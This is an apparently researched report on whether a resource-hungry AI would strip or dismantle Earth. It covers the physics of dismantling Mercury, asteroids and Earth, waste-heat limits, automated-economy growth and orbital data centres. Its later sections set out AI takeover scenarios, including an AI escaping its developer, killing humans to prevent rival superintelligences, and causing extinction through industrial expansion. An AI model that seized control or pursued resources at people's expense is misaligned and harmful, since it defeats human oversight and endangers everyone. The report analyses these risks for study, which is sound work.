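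The corrected limit doesn't apply to the plan, although the plan's final power is still about 200 times higher. The large mirrors in Armstrong and Sandberg's preprint would focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells in space, which would turn part of it into useful work before it was sent to Mercury. One of the paper's authors made the same point in a reply to the critic.

Electricity and laser light can heat a target to any temperature, however cool their original source was. A solar panel can power an electric arc hotter than the Sun's surface. The second law of thermodynamics requires only that total entropy, a measure of how far energy has spread out, doesn't fall. Heat carries more entropy per joule at lower temperatures. If a collector turns a third of its sunlight into work and releases the rest as heat at 400 K, that heat carries away almost ten times the entropy that arrived with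 the sunlight. Because the waste heat takes this entropy into space, the builder can concentrate the work as much as needed.

The critic then asked how the machinery would avoid melting. Leitl raised the same objection, and it is much stronger than the critic's previous one. The critic thought the plan would need radiators with more than a billion times Mercury's surface area. Radiating 10²⁴ W at 1,000 K would take about 240,000 times Mercury's surface area, which is still more than the surface area of the Sun.

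### Boiling the planet

If no machine has to stay on the surface, the surface can be at any temperature. Heating and vaporising iron takes about 8 MJ/kg, so vaporising Mercury and lifting it away would take very roughly 4.4 × 10³⁰ J, two and a half times its binding energy. Rock would take more energy than iron if the heat broke it into separate atoms.

thequantummilkman calculates that the Sun's whole output would heat Mercury to 97,000 K. The average iron atom would move at about 6 km/s and the average silicon atom at 8.6 km/s, both faster than Mercury's escape speed. The post proposes doing this with mirrors, but mirrors can't heat anything above 5,772 K. At that temperature, the average iron atom moves at only about 1.5 km/s and the average silicon atom at 2.1 km/s. Continued heating could still drive some of the vapour off, but much of it would probably remain as a thick atmosphere that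 kept light from reaching the ground. Lasers could heat the vapour further.

The builder would still have to catch the vapour, and Leitl saw no way to trap such a large flow of gas. Bradbury proposed catching it with thin, cool surfaces around the planet. Different elements would settle at different distances, much as they did when the Solar System formed.

Condensing vapour releases the heat that went into boiling it. For iron this is about 6 MJ/kg, so a surface collecting one kilogram per square metre per second, as in Bradbury's example, would have to radiate about 6 megawatts per square metre. To do that, it would have to be at about 3,200 K, which is above iron's normal boiling point, so the iron wouldn't condense. Bradbury also described a much larger sphere of diamond-like radiators, 20 million km in radius, which could emit the Sun's entire output at about 1,080 K. At one kilogram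 per square metre, the sphere would use 1.5% of Mercury's mass, and it would extend a third of the way from Mercury to the Sun.

A slower project could use a smaller condenser. If lasers delivered 10²² W and the surface lost no heat by radiating, boiling the planet away would take about 14 years, and a condenser at 1,500 K would need a radius of about 41,000 km. Real losses would make it slower, and the builder would still have to get the beams through the condenser without the vapour blocking them. Vaporising the planet does avoid the surface limit, because it moves the heat to a structure that can be as large as necessary, but nobody has shown how to build or run the condenser.

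### Dyson's spinning planet

In 1966, Dyson proposed a way to take planets apart that supplies most of the energy as motion. In an interview recorded in 1998, Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, he explained that a homopolar generator could spin a planet faster and faster "until the equator flies away and it becomes a disc". A homopolar generator makes electricity from a conductor turning in a magnetic field, and it can run in reverse as a motor. Dyson said he was only showing that the laws of physics would allow aliens to do this, not advocating the project. He credited the idea to the science fiction writer Olaf Stapledon.

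The planet would be the moving part of the motor. In Armagh Planetarium's *Whatever Happened to Dyson Spheres*, the builders would lay metal grids over the planet and put enormous solar-powered satellites above it. The satellites' magnetic fields would push on the grids and gradually speed up the planet's rotation. The grids would push back on the satellites with equal force. According to *Xenology*, a book on the scientific study of extraterrestrial life, a continuous stream of satellites would have to fly past, each giving up some of its orbital momentum to the planet's spin.

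*Xenology* quotes Dyson as saying that an Earth-sized planet would start to come apart when it turned once in about 100 minutes. This is plausible, because a satellite skimming Earth's surface would take 84 minutes to complete an orbit, and a fast-spinning planet bulges at the equator, which lengthens the orbit's period. At that rate, Earth would have about 4.4 × 10³¹ J of rotational energy if it kept its present shape, or nearly a fifth of its binding energy. The rest would have to be added by continuing to spin the planet up as it shed material. Matter that just lifts off the equator is in orbit, with half the kinetic energy it needs to escape.

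Armagh Planetarium says that taking apart a planet like Jupiter would take tens of thousands of years. Over 30,000 years, Jupiter would require an average power of about 2 × 10²⁴ W, or half a percent of the Sun's output. Earth would require 2.6 × 10²⁰ W over the same period, about 1,500 times the sunlight it receives.

Spinning up a planet still produces heat because electrical resistance warms the grids. Dismantling Earth in 30,000 years would need an efficiency of about 90% if the surface stayed at 1,000 K, and more than 99.9% at 300 K. The planet's changing shape would also heat its interior. The main advantage is that the builder needs no diggers or launch tracks, because the material leaves by itself once the equator moves fast enough. Dyson's long schedule also makes the heat easier to manage. The method is a serious alternative to mass drivers for a builder in no hurry.

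Spinning Mercury apart with light wouldn't work, because light carries very little momentum for its energy. thequantummilkman estimates that the Sun's full output, striking one side of the planet, would bring the equator to escape speed in 11 years, though the post's figures for Mercury's mass and radius give about 14. Even at escape speed, only about one part in 70,000 of the absorbed energy would go into motion, and the rest would heat the planet far past boiling.

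### Stopping early, and switching to asteroids

A builder that needs only a small part of the planet can work within the heat limit. At 1,000 K and 50% efficiency, Mercury can lose 470 million tonnes a second, so the time needed depends on the swarm's mass. A full sphere of collectors at Mercury's distance would take about 2,800 years at 1 kg per square metre, or about 22 years if the collectors were only bare iron film at 8 grams per square metre. Raising the efficiency to 90% would shorten these times to about 310 years and two and a half years, respectively. Making the collectors thin is the simplest way to deal with the heat limit, and it also makes the swarm grow faster.

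Asteroids can provide more material at low temperatures. Leitl called them "fundamentally much easier" because they have weak gravity and a large surface area for their volume, the two factors that matter for the heat-limited time. He thought a builder wouldn't need to launch the material, only move it to the rim, which would gradually flatten the body.

Bradbury was concerned that asteroids get much less sunlight, which slows the start of exponential growth. He suggested working on Mercury and the asteroids at the same time, or mining Mercury until it melted and then using its collectors to power the work on the asteroids. The second plan fits the heat limit well. Dismantling the 50 km asteroid in three years at 50% efficiency takes about 30 terawatts, less than twice humanity's power use in 2019. A laser with a mirror about six metres wide could keep its beam on an asteroid that size from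 the far side of Mercury's orbit.

Because the builder could work on many asteroids at once, the total time would depend on the largest ones. Ceres would take about 1,900 years if its waste heat were radiated at 300 K, or 15 years at 1,000 K. Without Ceres, the builder would still have more than half of the belt's mass. About 250 asteroids 50 km in radius would have as much mass as the bare iron film at Mercury's distance, and the belt has more than 200 that are at least that large, some of them much larger.

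A co-author of the 31-year plan has since moved toward this approach. In the reply to the online critic, the co-author favoured very light foil collectors and said they would need only the biggest asteroids, leaving Mercury "safe". The reply agreed that waste heat could slow mining concentrated in one place, but considered this a smaller problem than working out how many of each kind of machine to build, and when.

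## What would happen to Earth while industry was still growing on it?

Industry that kept growing on Earth would make the planet too hot to live on long before it could take the planet apart. A few degrees of warming would do serious harm. Ellery puts humanity's power use at about 2 × 10¹³ W, and after roughly ten more doublings the waste heat could start to evaporate the oceans. On Mercury, a builder would only have to keep its machines from failing, and some of them might work at hundreds of degrees.

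### Mining, exporting and dismantling

People arguing about an AI "using up" Earth often do not distinguish between mining Earth for use on Earth, exporting part of its crust, and dismantling the whole planet.

Material mined for use on Earth doesn't have to be lifted into space, which saves 63 MJ per kilogram. Earth already has mines, smelters, power stations and chip factories, while a project on Mercury would have to start with whatever a rocket could deliver. Almost any builder would therefore begin on Earth, even if it planned to do most of its work elsewhere.

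Mining alone could still ruin the surface. People now extract roughly 100 billion tonnes of rock, ore, fuel and crops a year. After six doublings, this would be equivalent to stripping 16 mm of rock from all the land on Earth every year. After twelve and a half doublings, it would be 1.4 metres a year. The planet would have lost no mass, and its binding energy would be practically unchanged.

The energy needed for exports depends on how much mass leaves Earth. Sending a million-tonne factory to start an industry on another body takes 6 × 10¹⁶ J, about what the world now uses in 52 minutes. Exporting enough iron for the bare film around the Sun at Mercury's distance would take as much energy as the world would use in 33 million years at today's rate, and dismantling Earth would take about 390 billion years' worth.

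### How much heat the surface can take

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W of sunlight and radiates the same amount back to space. Reactors, engines and burning fuel add heat, so the planet warms until it radiates that heat too. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a 1% increase in power raises the temperature by about 0.25%. Seen from space, Earth radiates like a body at 255 K, so waste heat equal to 1% of the absorbed sunlight warms it by about 0.6 K.

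The table assumes that all the power people use ends up as new heat at the surface.

| Doublings from today | Power used (W) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.016% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 0.13% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1% | 0.7 |
| 9 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 8.4% | 5 |
| 12.5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 95% | 46 |

Feedbacks would make the real warming larger, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. One per cent of absorbed sunlight is 2.4 watts per square metre, about three fifths of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Climate scientists' central estimate is that such a doubling would eventually warm Earth by about 3 °C, so an extra 1% would warm it by nearly 2 °C, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases.

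The bottom row of the table greatly understates the effect. Water vapour prevents a planet with oceans from radiating much more than about 300 watts per square metre, and Earth already radiates 238. After about ten and a half more doublings, industry would add roughly another 60, and the surface could no longer lose heat as fast as it arrived, so the oceans would keep evaporating.

Solar panels on the ground would add less heat than reactors, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. In a bright desert, they also absorb light that the sand would have reflected, which can add about as much heat as the electricity they produce. Land area also limits how much power they can supply. Panels covering all the land and delivering 40 watts per square metre would supply 6 × 10¹⁵ W, only a little over eight doublings of today's power use.

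A builder could also cool Earth by shading it. Ellery mentions a solar shield of separate satellites flying in formation between Earth and the Sun. Blocking a tenth of the sunlight would allow ten times as much waste heat as the 1% budget, but that is only about three more doublings. Blocking all of it would allow 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W of waste heat at today's average temperature, but Earth would be too dark for plants to grow.

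In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, calls waste heat the hardest of Earth's physical limits to engineer around. He expects it to push industry off the planet eventually.

### The oceans would boil first

Heating the oceans to boiling point and turning them into steam takes about 4 × 10²⁷ J. This is as much energy as the Sun emits in ten seconds, and less than 0.002% of Earth's binding energy. A launch system that turned half its electricity into motion would release that much waste heat while removing a layer about 40 metres thick from the land and seabed.

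The oceans would survive if the builder worked slowly enough for the heat to escape. A builder that ran its launchers at 1,000 K all over the surface would need at least 270,000 years to dismantle Earth, but in about four years it would produce enough waste heat to boil the oceans.

Suppose instead that exports used the whole 1% heat budget, and that launching wasted as much energy as it put into lifting. Earth could then export about 19,000 tonnes a second, or 600 billion tonnes a year. Exporting a million-tonne factory would use the full budget for less than a minute. Exporting the iron film would take about 540,000 years. Exporting the whole planet would take 6.5 billion years, or about 11 billion if the heat budget shrank along with the surface. Either is longer than the roughly 5 billion years before the Sun starts to swell into a red giant.

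Launchers that were 99% efficient could remove the film in about 5,400 years and the planet in 66 million years on the same heat budget. But Mercury and the asteroids have no such budget, so a builder that wanted to keep Earth habitable would have little reason to take bulk material from it.

### How fast could an automated economy grow?

If energy use grew 2% a year, roughly the rate of recent decades, it would reach the 1% budget in two centuries. An economy that no longer needed human workers might reach it much sooner.

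One way to estimate its growth is to put AI workers into a standard economic model. *Taking AGI Literally Bananas* (2026), a blog post, starts with 100 million AIs that can each do a person's job and doubles their number every year. It uses the Cobb–Douglas formula, in which output depends on capital K and labour L:

output = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3).

With the same machines and twice the labour, output rises by 59%. The post's figure of a third doesn't match the formula. The extra output goes into more machines, so the whole economy is soon doubling about once a year. But the formula treats labour and capital as two totals, and it doesn't account for whether steelworks and machine shops could supply one another that quickly.

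Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, tests exactly that. Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from every other. He adds data on how much equipment each sector needs and how quickly it wears out. If x is the list of every sector's yearly output, then with nothing left over for consumers

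x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

Ax is the goods used up in production, Dx is the goods that replace worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. The largest g that satisfies the equation is called the von Neumann growth rate. In an economy with a single product, each dollar of output might use up 60 cents of goods and repairs and require 50 cents' worth of equipment. That would leave 40 cents for new equipment, so g would be 0.40/0.50, or 0.8 per year.

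Binder then replaces the workers with machines. A robot that costs $30,000 and works almost around the clock at $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. He estimates that a $425,000 share of a data centre, which does the mental work of more than a hundred workers, pays for itself in about a week. At the same $30 an hour it would take closer to three weeks, but the difference hardly affects the result, because factories and machinery limit growth far more than robots and computers do.

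The table shows how the growth rate falls as Binder adds costs and delays, for factories that run day and night except for normal maintenance. The last column is this report's calculation of how long energy use would take to grow from today's level to the 1% budget if it grew as fast as output.

| What the model includes | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) | Time to the 1% heat budget (years) |
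|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Mining and fuel needing twice the equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 | 6 |
| Delays of 1 month for equipment, 6 for buildings | 0.59 | 1.2 | 7 |
| Part of output going to consumers | 0.32 | 2.2 | 13 |

If the factories never stopped at all, the last two doubling times would fall to about nine months and 1.2 years.

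These rates apply to an economy already rebuilt for growth. Machinery would make up 17% of its output, compared with 1% in the US today, and construction 20%, compared with 5%. Binder expects this rebuilding to take several years, but in the second part of the series he finds that the economy could still be many times its present size within a decade of full automation. Energy use might grow faster than output during the rebuilding, because metals and machinery take more energy per dollar than services do.

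Fossil fuels would cause trouble before waste heat did. Binder calculates that doubling today's economy twice would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Running everything on solar power with four hours of battery storage lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45 per year, and nuclear power lowers it to 0.50. A reader objected that four hours of storage is too little for reliable power, and Binder agreed.

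Faster growth would require different technology. Binder compares sectors by payback time, the time each needs to produce enough to replace its own equipment and supplies, and finds that solar power is the bottleneck in an all-electric economy. Today's panels have a payback time of about 1.6 years, compared with less than three weeks for iron and steel. He therefore designed a panel more like plastic sheeting, which weighs about 100 grams per square metre and lasts only one year. Including storage and 1,000 km of power lines, such a system could generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI describes Binder's work as the only public example it knows of this kind of analysis, and gives its doubling time as a matter of weeks.

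If the whole economy doubled every three weeks, its energy use would grow from today's level to the 1% budget in about four months. But the design covers only energy, and Binder thinks robots and chips could slow the rest of the economy because they have longer supply chains. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling. They place it after a phase in which AI directs human workers.

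The one-year figure is more credible than the three-week one because it relies on factories that exist. It still describes what an automated economy could do if its owners chose to reinvest nearly everything. When reposting an interview with Binder by Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Vasco Grilo similarly wrote that the work shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. One answer was that arms races have no natural limit, which is a reason to think the growth could happen but doesn't show that it will.

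### When would industry move into orbit?

Several companies already plan to put data centres in orbit, mainly because electricity on the ground is hard to get. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for satellites carrying its AI chips. Early in 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) reports later applications for 88,000 satellites from the startup Starcloud and 51,600 from Blue Origin. According to The Intercept (2026), Starcloud is also working toward a single 5-gigawatt station.

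The orbital computing projects launched so far are much smaller. Starcloud launched a 60 kg test satellite with one Nvidia chip in 2025, and a Chinese project has 12 satellites in orbit that have run an AI model.

Forethought compares the cost of a gigawatt of computing over five years on the ground and in orbit. The chips cost $25.6 billion in either place. The total on the ground is about $37 billion for the cheaper designs. In orbit, the total would be $48 billion if launching cost $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100, and $30 billion at $50. The $35 billion and $30 billion figures also assume lighter hardware.

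Launching now costs about $1,500 per kilogram. Cutting that to $100 depends on Starship, SpaceX's large rocket, flying about ten times before it wears out. As of early 2026, SpaceX had reflown a booster but had never recovered an upper stage for reuse. Forethought thinks orbital data centres could compete on cost within three to five years if development stays on track, and that most new computing capacity could plausibly go to space during the 2030s. Its slow case has 4 GW launched in 2031, and its fast case has up to 100 GW in orbit by the end of 2030.

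A graphics chip in space can shed its heat if it is connected to a radiator. Critics often say that cooling rules out running chips there, and one told The Intercept that a chip switched on in space "would melt", which is true of a bare chip. Forethought calculated that a radiator panel at 20 °C would shed 633 watts per square metre, counting both sides. A reader pointed out that this undercounted the heat arriving from Earth, and the corrected figure is 522 watts. At that rate, a gigawatt would need about 1.9 square kilometres of panels. A co-author of the report accepted the correction, which would add about 1% to the total cost, and suggested turning the panels edge-on to the Sun to raise the figure to about 650 watts.

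Broken chips are a more serious problem. About 9% fail each year in data centres on the ground, where technicians replace them. At that rate, a satellite that nobody can repair loses about 38% of its computing power in five years, and the solar panels and radiators that served the broken chips are wasted. Links between satellites are also too slow for training the largest AI models, so the first orbital centres would probably only run models that had already been trained.

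Moving computers to orbit would greatly reduce the heat they add to Earth. In Forethought's slow case, each Starship carries about 3.7 megawatts of computing. The methane for one launch releases about 5 × 10¹³ J, as much heat as those computers would produce in five months. If the computers ran for five years in orbit, they would therefore add about a twelfth as much heat to Earth as they would on the ground, not counting the energy used to make them.

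Even if data centres moved to orbit, the factories would still be on Earth. In Binder's fast-growing economy, data centres account for only 0.5% of output, while construction, machinery and metals account for more than 40%. Even 100 GW in orbit would be half a percent of humanity's present power use. Moving most of the heat off Earth would require mines and factories on the Moon or the asteroids, and companies' plans for those are much vaguer. In the discussion of Forethought's report, one of its authors cited SpaceX's long-term plans for a lunar industrial base, followed by a Dyson swarm, as a reason to expect the company to invest heavily in orbital computing.

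### Launch costs, regulation and slow hardware

All of this could take much longer than the fast estimates suggest, and robots might be the slowest part. Binder's AI Frontiers article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that AI able to do intellectual work could also do physical work, because the machinery is fairly easy to build. This is the weakest step in his case, since the input-output tables contain no evidence about whether a robot can do a plumber's job. The cost of the robots matters less, because even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, the doubling time for factories running day and night rises only from 0.9 to 1.5 years, not counting mining costs and delays.

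Chips could also hold growth back. Readers of Binder's work argued that the most advanced chip factories are so complicated and slow to build that extra money might not speed up their construction. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, but acknowledged that his data might hide a bottleneck inside a larger sector.

Even much slower growth would only postpone the heat problem. If slow hardware lengthened the doubling time to ten years, industry's heat would reach the 1% budget in about 60 years and match the sunlight Earth absorbs in about 125.

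Regulation could do more, because governments could limit waste heat directly. But as with carbon dioxide, each country would be tempted to leave the restraint to others, because it would keep the benefits of its own growth while everyone shared the warming. A country that held back could also quickly fall behind. In Binder's example, two equal economies can both grow at 0.8 per year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first is about twice as large after two years.

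Local planning rules could also push industry into space sooner. Local opposition had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of US data-centre projects by mid-2025, according to an industry tracker that Forethought cites. Satellites avoid these rules, but US regulators currently limit Starship to 145 launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt of computing. Forethought estimates that the limit would have to rise at least 35-fold for orbital data centres to matter.

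High launch costs and limits on launches would slow the move to space without slowing growth on Earth, which would make Earth hotter. Forethought's forecast assumes that AI doesn't transform the economy, and Forethought is unsure what would happen if it did. It suggests that AI could make the move happen sooner, or that the rush to grow could first lead to an oil and gas boom on the ground. If the economy doubled its energy use every year, energy use on the ground would rise by 20,000 gigawatts in the first year, while 145 Starships could put half a gigawatt into orbit.

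## Would an AI that wanted resources strip Earth early, late or not at all?

An AI that wanted as much energy and matter as possible would have good reasons to use Earth's surface early, but few reasons to take the whole planet apart until it had used Mercury and captured much of the Sun's light. Losing the surface would be enough to kill the people living on Earth. Both sides accept that an AI that left Earth alone would be giving up very little of the energy and matter within its reach, so they mostly argue about whether it would care enough to do so.

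The argument assumes an AI that can run mines, factories and rockets without human help, that nobody can stop, and whose goals give human survival little or no weight. It also assumes that more resources would always help the AI meet its goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, defends that last assumption on commercial grounds. He argues that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He adds that an AI with a hundred different goals would need only one open-ended goal to want all of the Sun's power. Ryan Greenblatt similarly argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that if several AIs held power and only some wanted rapid growth, it would happen anyway unless the others stopped them.

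These are reasons to expect that somebody will build an AI with large ambitions, not evidence that any existing system has them.

### Early: the AI starts here

The main reasons for using Earth early come from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI would already be on Earth. It could use the oceans to cool its computers and turn rock into probes for other stars. Waiting would also mean losing distant galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying them out of reach.

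An AI that wanted resources could mine Earth while also sending machines to the asteroids. As long as all its factories were on Earth, the nearest ore would be the easiest to get. A common objection is that the asteroids contain far more accessible metal, so the AI wouldn't need Earth's. One reply is that people still dig strip mines in Australia despite the metal in the asteroids. An AI would find spaceflight much easier than people do, but it would find strip mining easier too.

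The comparison with Australia fits the first few years best. People mine in Australia partly because their customers are on Earth. Once most of the AI's factories were in space, ore from Earth would be among the most energy-intensive to deliver, because Earth has the strongest gravity of any rocky body in the Solar System.

Soares argued in 2023 that living things would also be useful as fuel. Working from memory, he thought that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground would release about ten times the energy that sunlight brings to it in a day. This is roughly right for land. All living matter contains about 2 × 10²² J, or 130 MJ per square metre of land, and the ground receives about 16 MJ per square metre a day. Burning all of this living matter would supply humanity's present energy use for about 30 years, so it could help a young industry grow faster, but a complete Dyson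 swarm would collect the same energy in about 50 microseconds.

Soares also argued that an AI might kill people for a reason that doesn't depend on resources. People who had built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build a second, and the first might find it easier to kill them than to guard against a rival. Shulman replied that even several AI guards per person would use little energy compared with what people need to live. His answer makes sense for an AI that is already in full control, but an AI still fighting for control might not be able to spare the guards.

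An AI in a hurry would have a reason to use Earth's surface, but not to dismantle the planet. In Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours*, six hours is how long the Sun's entire output would take to power the launch of probes to every reachable galaxy. Taking Earth apart requires about thirty times as much energy. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, builds on the same plan, which uses only a small fraction of one solar system's resources. An AI that cared most about reaching distant galaxies would therefore launch its probes long before it finished taking Earth apart.

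### Late: other bodies are better

Solar collectors made from Mercury recover the energy used to make them about ten times faster than collectors made from Earth, and asteroids shed waste heat more easily than planets do. An AI that weighed these differences would take bulk material from Mercury and the asteroids first.

Waiting would also make it much easier to supply the energy needed to take Earth apart. Earth's binding energy equals about 390 billion years of humanity's present energy use, but only seven and a half days of the sunlight that a full swarm would capture.

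In *The Limits to AIs*, Bardi expects AIs to leave most of Earth alone even then. He compares them with trees, which shade out grass on low ground but can't grow above a certain altitude. A solar panel in space near Earth receives about 1,360 watts per square metre without interruption, while the best sites on the ground average about 200. Geological processes have concentrated Earth's minerals into rich deposits, but lifting them into space takes a lot of energy. He therefore thinks AIs would live mostly in orbit, get many of their minerals from the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, and keep some panels in Earth's deserts. People would have the cloudy and cold regions. He estimates that 30 to 40% of the ice-free land is poor for solar power but reasonably good for people.

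This boundary depends on solar panels being scarce. Bardi assumes that AIs would save their limited minerals for the sunniest places, but a self-replicating industry could fill those places and then spread to less sunny ones. Cloudy regions would also be a poor refuge if industry in the deserts made the whole planet too hot.

### Never: Earth is too small to matter

In Axios' *Computers to be smarter than man by 2050 says AI expert* (2017), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicts that AIs will see little point in staying in "our bit of the biosphere" and will colonise the Milky Way within a couple of million years. In a keynote reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he points out that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

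He then adds, "It's not going to stay like that", which weakens the case for Earth being safe. The AIs he describes would go into space to collect the rest of the sunlight, and their collectors could put Earth in the dark. He explains why AIs would want to leave Earth but gives no reason why they would protect it.

An AI might also leave Earth intact to study its life, which may be extremely rare. Billions of years of evolution have produced information that no asteroid contains. But the AI might still take Earth apart later if it had learned all it wanted, or decided that samples and recordings were enough.

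Yudkowsky answered the argument from Earth's small size in 2024. He was replying to "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster, and who often claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. He accepted that Earth's share is tiny. With R as Earth's radius and r as its distance from the Sun, Earth intercepts

πR² / 4πr² = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

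of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. Yudkowsky's point is that a low price isn't a reason to pay.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses anthills to make the same point, since most people could easily keep the nearest one supplied with sugar but don't. At 100 watts each, eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would still spend those 800 gigawatts on something it cared about more. (The supplement also gives Earth's share of sunlight as a percentage that is a hundred times too high, although its "one part in 2.2 billion" is correct.)

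Some critics thought Arnault was a bad example because he has given away large sums. Others said humanity would be asking to keep what it already had, like the former owner of a small company asking the billionaire who seized it for the $77 a year it used to earn. Earth also makes up only 0.2% of the planets' mass, and people set aside a larger share of land than that for parks. These are fair reasons to doubt that a powerful AI would be completely ungenerous. But people protect parks because they value them, so the examples support Yudkowsky's narrower point that Earth's small share of the mass won't save it on its own.

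### Could people earn their sunlight?

People might instead offer the AI something in return. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the more productive country needs 26 hours of work and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need 25 and 45 hours.

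The example assumes that both countries keep their land and workers. It leaves out the possibility that the stronger country would gain more by taking the weaker one's land. For trade to protect Earth, people would have to use its sunlight to make something worth more to the AI than whatever the AI could make with the same light.

If people had only their thinking to sell, they would find it very difficult to outbid the AI for all the sunlight that reaches Earth. At about 20 watts each, eight billion human brains use 160 gigawatts, about a millionth of that sunlight. A watt used in a human brain would therefore have to be worth about a million times as much to the AI as a watt used in its own computers.

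### Leaving a gap in the swarm

A swarm enclosing the Sun could kill almost everything on Earth without touching the planet. Plants would die from lack of light. Earth would more likely warm than cool, although Soares wrote that life would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun. The swarm would have to radiate away the energy it captured, and if it did so evenly in all directions, Earth would receive as much power in infrared as it now gets in sunlight. Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight but would absorb nearly all of the infrared, so it would take in about 40% more heat than it does today.

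Leaving a gap in the swarm to let sunlight reach Earth could mean giving up much more sunlight than Earth receives. Collectors at Mercury's distance overtake Earth every 116 days, so the gap would have to move through the swarm to stay between Earth and the Sun. Each collector could turn edge-on while it crossed the gap, which would take up to six and a half hours.

The gap would also have to be much wider than Earth, because the Sun is much wider than Earth. To leave the Sun's whole disc visible from Earth, a gap at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 km across. About one part in 73,000 of the Sun's light would pass through it, roughly 30,000 times as much as Earth intercepts. The AI could catch most of the extra light with collectors farther out. Without them, the equivalent sum for Arnault would rise from $77 to $2.3 million.

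The swarm's infrared is a bigger problem for Earth than its shade. If the swarm radiated evenly and let sunlight through a gap, Earth would absorb its usual 238 watts per square metre of sunlight plus about 340 of infrared. The total is nearly twice the roughly 300 watts per square metre at which the oceans would keep evaporating. A swarm that caught only 0.7% of the Sun's light would use up the whole 1% heat budget. In the rebuilt Mercury schedule, the swarm is about that size when the last of the planet leaves.

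The AI could avoid this by pointing its radiators away from Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares think that preserving Earth is probably possible but would take deliberate effort. Their conclusion is more reliable than the figure of one part in 2.2 billion, which leaves out most of that effort.

### Would slight concern be enough?

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, thinks an AI takeover could easily kill billions of people, but he doubts that the AI would be completely indifferent to humans. In 2023, he estimated that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only about a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting animals, the environment and many other causes. If an AI's preferences were as mixed as people's, even a very small preference for keeping humans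 alive could be enough to save humanity. Shulman agreed with almost all of this.

Soares replied that the AI would also have to care in the right way. It might grant people's wishes so literally that people destroyed themselves, or change them into something easier to satisfy. He thinks that few of the many ways to care about a weaker creature would leave people living as they would want to.

Yudkowsky replies that human kindness came from particular accidents of evolution that AI training won't repeat. He lists about ten, such as the need to trade favours and the habit of using empathy to understand others. Christiano thinks the list supports the opposite conclusion. If so many separate causes can produce kindness, it probably isn't rare, and AI training could produce it too, because developers train AIs to imitate human writing and reward them for seeming kind. But he is convinced by one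 argument for the other side, that evolution shaped people mostly before they were clever enough to do without kindness, while developers can keep training an AI as it becomes more capable.

Humans, the only known highly intelligent species, have at least some kindness toward weaker creatures. One example is too little to show that AIs will have it too, but it makes it hard to defend being nearly certain that they won't.

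The AI might also expect someone else to reward it for sparing people. It could meet aliens who cared how it had treated its makers, or suspect that it was in a simulation designed to test it. Some researchers take seriously the idea of acausal trade, in which parties that can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. Soares answers that kind aliens would have many other uses for their resources. An AI could also kill everyone and store scans of their brains in case a buyer appeared, though most people would not count that as survival.

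In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that an AI that took over would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that this wouldn't be enough. He concludes that industrial growth would cause human extinction in about 15% of AI takeovers. Including deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that wanted to kill people raises his estimate of the extinction risk to 25%. He expects half of all people to die on average.

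He calls these "pretty low-effort notes", and the percentages are personal judgements. One reader found his reasoning sensible but put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15%, which would reverse the conclusion.

Violence could also determine what happens to Earth before the energy needed to take it apart became relevant. Levin argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that people would fight back, so they are unlikely to die passively as industry grows. He expects either relatively few deaths or complete extinction. Christiano also thinks conflict is a more likely cause of mass death than an indifferent AI gathering resources.

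### The price of light, surface and mass

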